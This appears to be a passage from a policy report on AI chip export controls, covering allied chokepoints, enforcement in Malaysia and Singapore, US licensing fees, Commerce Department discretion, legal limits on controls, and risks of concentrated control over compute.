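| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV machines | Has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 |
| Taiwan | Advanced logic chips and packaging | Put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025 |
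| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Little independent use |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and specialty chemicals | Controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since 2023 |

These five governments hold very unequal power. South Korea has authority over the companies that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but those companies need American equipment. In August 2025 the US announced that it would end the standing permission Samsung and SK Hynix had to bring such equipment into their factories in China. It later gave them yearly approvals instead.

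The smaller holders have sometimes used their position in disputes unrelated to AI. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced laborers. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted Taiwan's representative office out of its capital. Taiwan suspended the limits within days.

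The European Union has less of this power than its companies' importance suggests. ASML is Dutch and Zeiss is German, but member governments, not the EU, issue export licenses. The EU's own strength is its market, which it uses through laws such as the AI Act, but it has to buy its accelerators from American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated ten member states as close allies and capped chip exports to the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, even though goods move freely among all of them. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones.

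Europeans had complained about this dependence before. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes France's AI Commission as saying that President Biden's AI order would strengthen American dominance by slowing foreign developers. The Dutch government could retaliate by withholding ASML's machines, but TSMC needs those machines to make the chips that Europe buys.

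### Countries that others' licenses bind

The November rule lets American officials decide who can receive many of the chips for Malaysia's data centers, and Washington expects Malaysia to help enforce it. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially explained its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He later told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

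On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His objection has little legal effect because the license requirement binds the seller. Malaysia can't supply the chips itself if the US refuses.

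Malaysia also has some power, because it controls land, electricity and customs inspections, and American officials need its help to find out where chips go after they arrive. Singapore has similar power. It confirmed in November that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Newsday, 2026). If either government stopped cooperating, the US could refuse licenses for that whole country, but that would also hurt American companies that sell chips and cloud services there.

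### Rivals, revenue and safety

The US has used its power over hardware mainly to hold back China, but also to win commitments from friendly buyers. The Emirati company G42, for example, cut its ties to Chinese suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025, Trump and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to guard against the diversion of American technology, and to build or finance data centers in the US at least as powerful as those in the Emirates.

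That November, the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. As far as the published terms show, "security" in these deals means keeping chips and technology away from China. A buyer could meet those terms and still release a dangerous model without testing it.

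The US government has also tried to earn money from licenses. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue, and in December he set the charge for the H200 at 25%. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected that the first deal made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025).

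That objection is hard to answer, because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make H200s in China any safer. And if the chips aren't dangerous there, the government has little security reason to restrict them. The charge could reduce Chinese purchases a little by raising the price, but it also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

The 25% charge has probably raised little money so far. The government granted H200 licenses only in May 2026, and Nvidia says they have attracted little interest. Less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter came from H200 sales in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, put revenue from the charge at $6.5 billion, which would require $26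 billion of sales.

Hardware has played almost no part in making developers test their models or limit dangerous abilities. Belfield proposes to change that with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Within each country, a company would have to accept oversight before it could gather enough chips for a frontier training run. Buyers would have a reason to cooperate, because they would gain chips and not just avoid punishment. But the plan depends on the United States letting an international body decide who can buy American products, and the US has shown no sign of wanting that.

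### One agency's discretion

American policy changes quickly because officials can change most of it without Congress. In 2025 the government restricted the H20, allowed it again, asked for a share of the revenue and then approved the more powerful H200. In each case, companies had strong reasons to lobby the few people who would decide.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department, the Defense and State Departments and the US trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "Commerce has the pen", he said (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also decided not to list more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek. When officials wanted Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, Lutnick's deputy reportedly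 told them Lutnick had objections.

Some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, CBS News reports in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Critics blame Lutnick's reportedly close relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Trump suggested instead that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile truce. Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that a person familiar with the BIS investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the department doesn't have to publish its reasons for leaving a company off the list.

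Press reports about Huang's ties to Megaspeed's former head then made inaction politically damaging. Within about a week, BIS issued the remote access rule and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

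The rule closed a gap that lawmakers had complained about for more than a year, so its timing probably had a lot to do with the scandal. Other departments can evidently take over export policy when the president lets them. That may correct a captured agency, but it also makes it harder for companies and allies to know whose promises they can rely on.

Companies also lobby Congress. In September 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep chip tracking out of the defense bill. They argued that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition. Even so, McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass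 three chip bills by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would codify restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so the president could not simply trade them away.

### What the law allows

Congress has not given any agency a general power to limit how many chips an American company uses in the United States, so a cap on domestic AI training would almost certainly need a new law.

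The 25% charge tests the limits of existing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) identifies three possible problems with it:

- Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. But the H200s bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires a test there, and the tariff exempts most or all domestic uses.
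- The 2018 export control law forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for a license.
- The Constitution bans taxes on exports. The government collects this one at import, but courts can look at what a tax does in practice.

The government can reply that a company could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a separate law on economic emergencies does not authorize tariffs, but it noted that Section 232 does authorize duties.

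The case against the charge looks stronger, but it may never reach a judge. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it could lose the licenses if it won. Two shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for company records. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that many others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers and American buyers who wait longer for chips. The argument relies on Trump's statements, which suggest that he would not have granted the licenses without the payments. Dong, who works for a group that promotes safe science through the law, wants someone to bring the case.

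Free speech law limits the government's power over hardware less than its power over software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

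Model weights are harder to classify, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or a set of instructions. A researcher who publishes them could argue they communicate scientific results to other researchers, while the government would probably compare them to the DVD program. BIS made a court case over this question less likely in November by repealing its control on weights. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

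The government can violate the First Amendment by restricting equipment, even equipment that expresses nothing itself, such as a chip. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. Three years later it let New York close a building that was used for prostitution but also contained a bookstore. Under these rulings, a limit on computing that applied to every developer would probably be constitutional, but officials could not refuse a company chips because they disliked its chatbot's politics.

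Privacy law may restrict inspections. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police demand hotels' guest records on the spot, because the hotels had no chance to object to a neutral official first. A law that gave inspectors instant access to cloud companies' customer records could have the same flaw. Bernabei and colleagues also expect resistance to monitoring inside chips, and point to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI break into a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the courts settled whether they could force a company to help.

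Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act lets state and local governments restrict people's lawful use of their own computing equipment only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws that censor speech, and few such laws pass it. The act could make it harder for Montana to limit training runs, but it can't stop the federal Bureau of Industry and Security from controlling exports, because federal law overrides state law.

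### The danger of central control

Besides cost and privacy, opponents of chip controls worry that if AI comes to do much of the world's valuable work, whoever allocates the chips will have power over nearly everything else. A government could deny computing power to its critics, supply it to its friends, and defend each decision as a matter of security.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme version. A leader who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a few people who controlled the systems could seize power without that cooperation. A single national AI project would make this easier, because no rival developer would have comparable systems.

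In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is brittle, because the safeguards of a few developers become single points of failure. They would rather strengthen defenses such as computer security so that society can survive the misuse of AI.

In June 2026, the US government issued an order against Anthropic based on evidence it never published, which gives critics reason to worry. But the order did not depend on chips, so giving up chip controls would not have prevented it.

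Those who want governments to use the power reply that companies already control the chips. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and voters cannot remove their executives. Governments also leave much of the enforcement of export rules to companies. According to McGuire, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. McGuire calls this, at a minimum, a massive compliance failure.

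Belfield would go beyond regulation and have the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by technology companies or by one country. Several governments could check one another better than one government could check itself. But most of the world would still be outside the project, and the governments running it would be regulating themselves.

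A government can regulate chips without owning the models trained on them, so it doesn't have to concentrate as much power as Belfield's project would. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no individual be able to direct the most capable systems alone, and that several institutions have access to them. Bernabei and colleagues would limit monitoring equipment to collecting necessary information, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and exclude the training data. House bill H.R. 6875 would generally require Congress to approve licenses to export certain chips to China, according to the Congressional Research Service.

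Published criteria and access to a court would also help, but American practice is uneven on both. The November rule at least publishes a numerical limit and invites comments, while the letter that shut down Fable 5 did neither. A company that BIS treats unfairly is also unlikely to win in court, because the 2018 law rules out most ordinary judicial review. As Dong explains, the company would have to show that BIS had violated the Constitution or a clear prohibition in the law.
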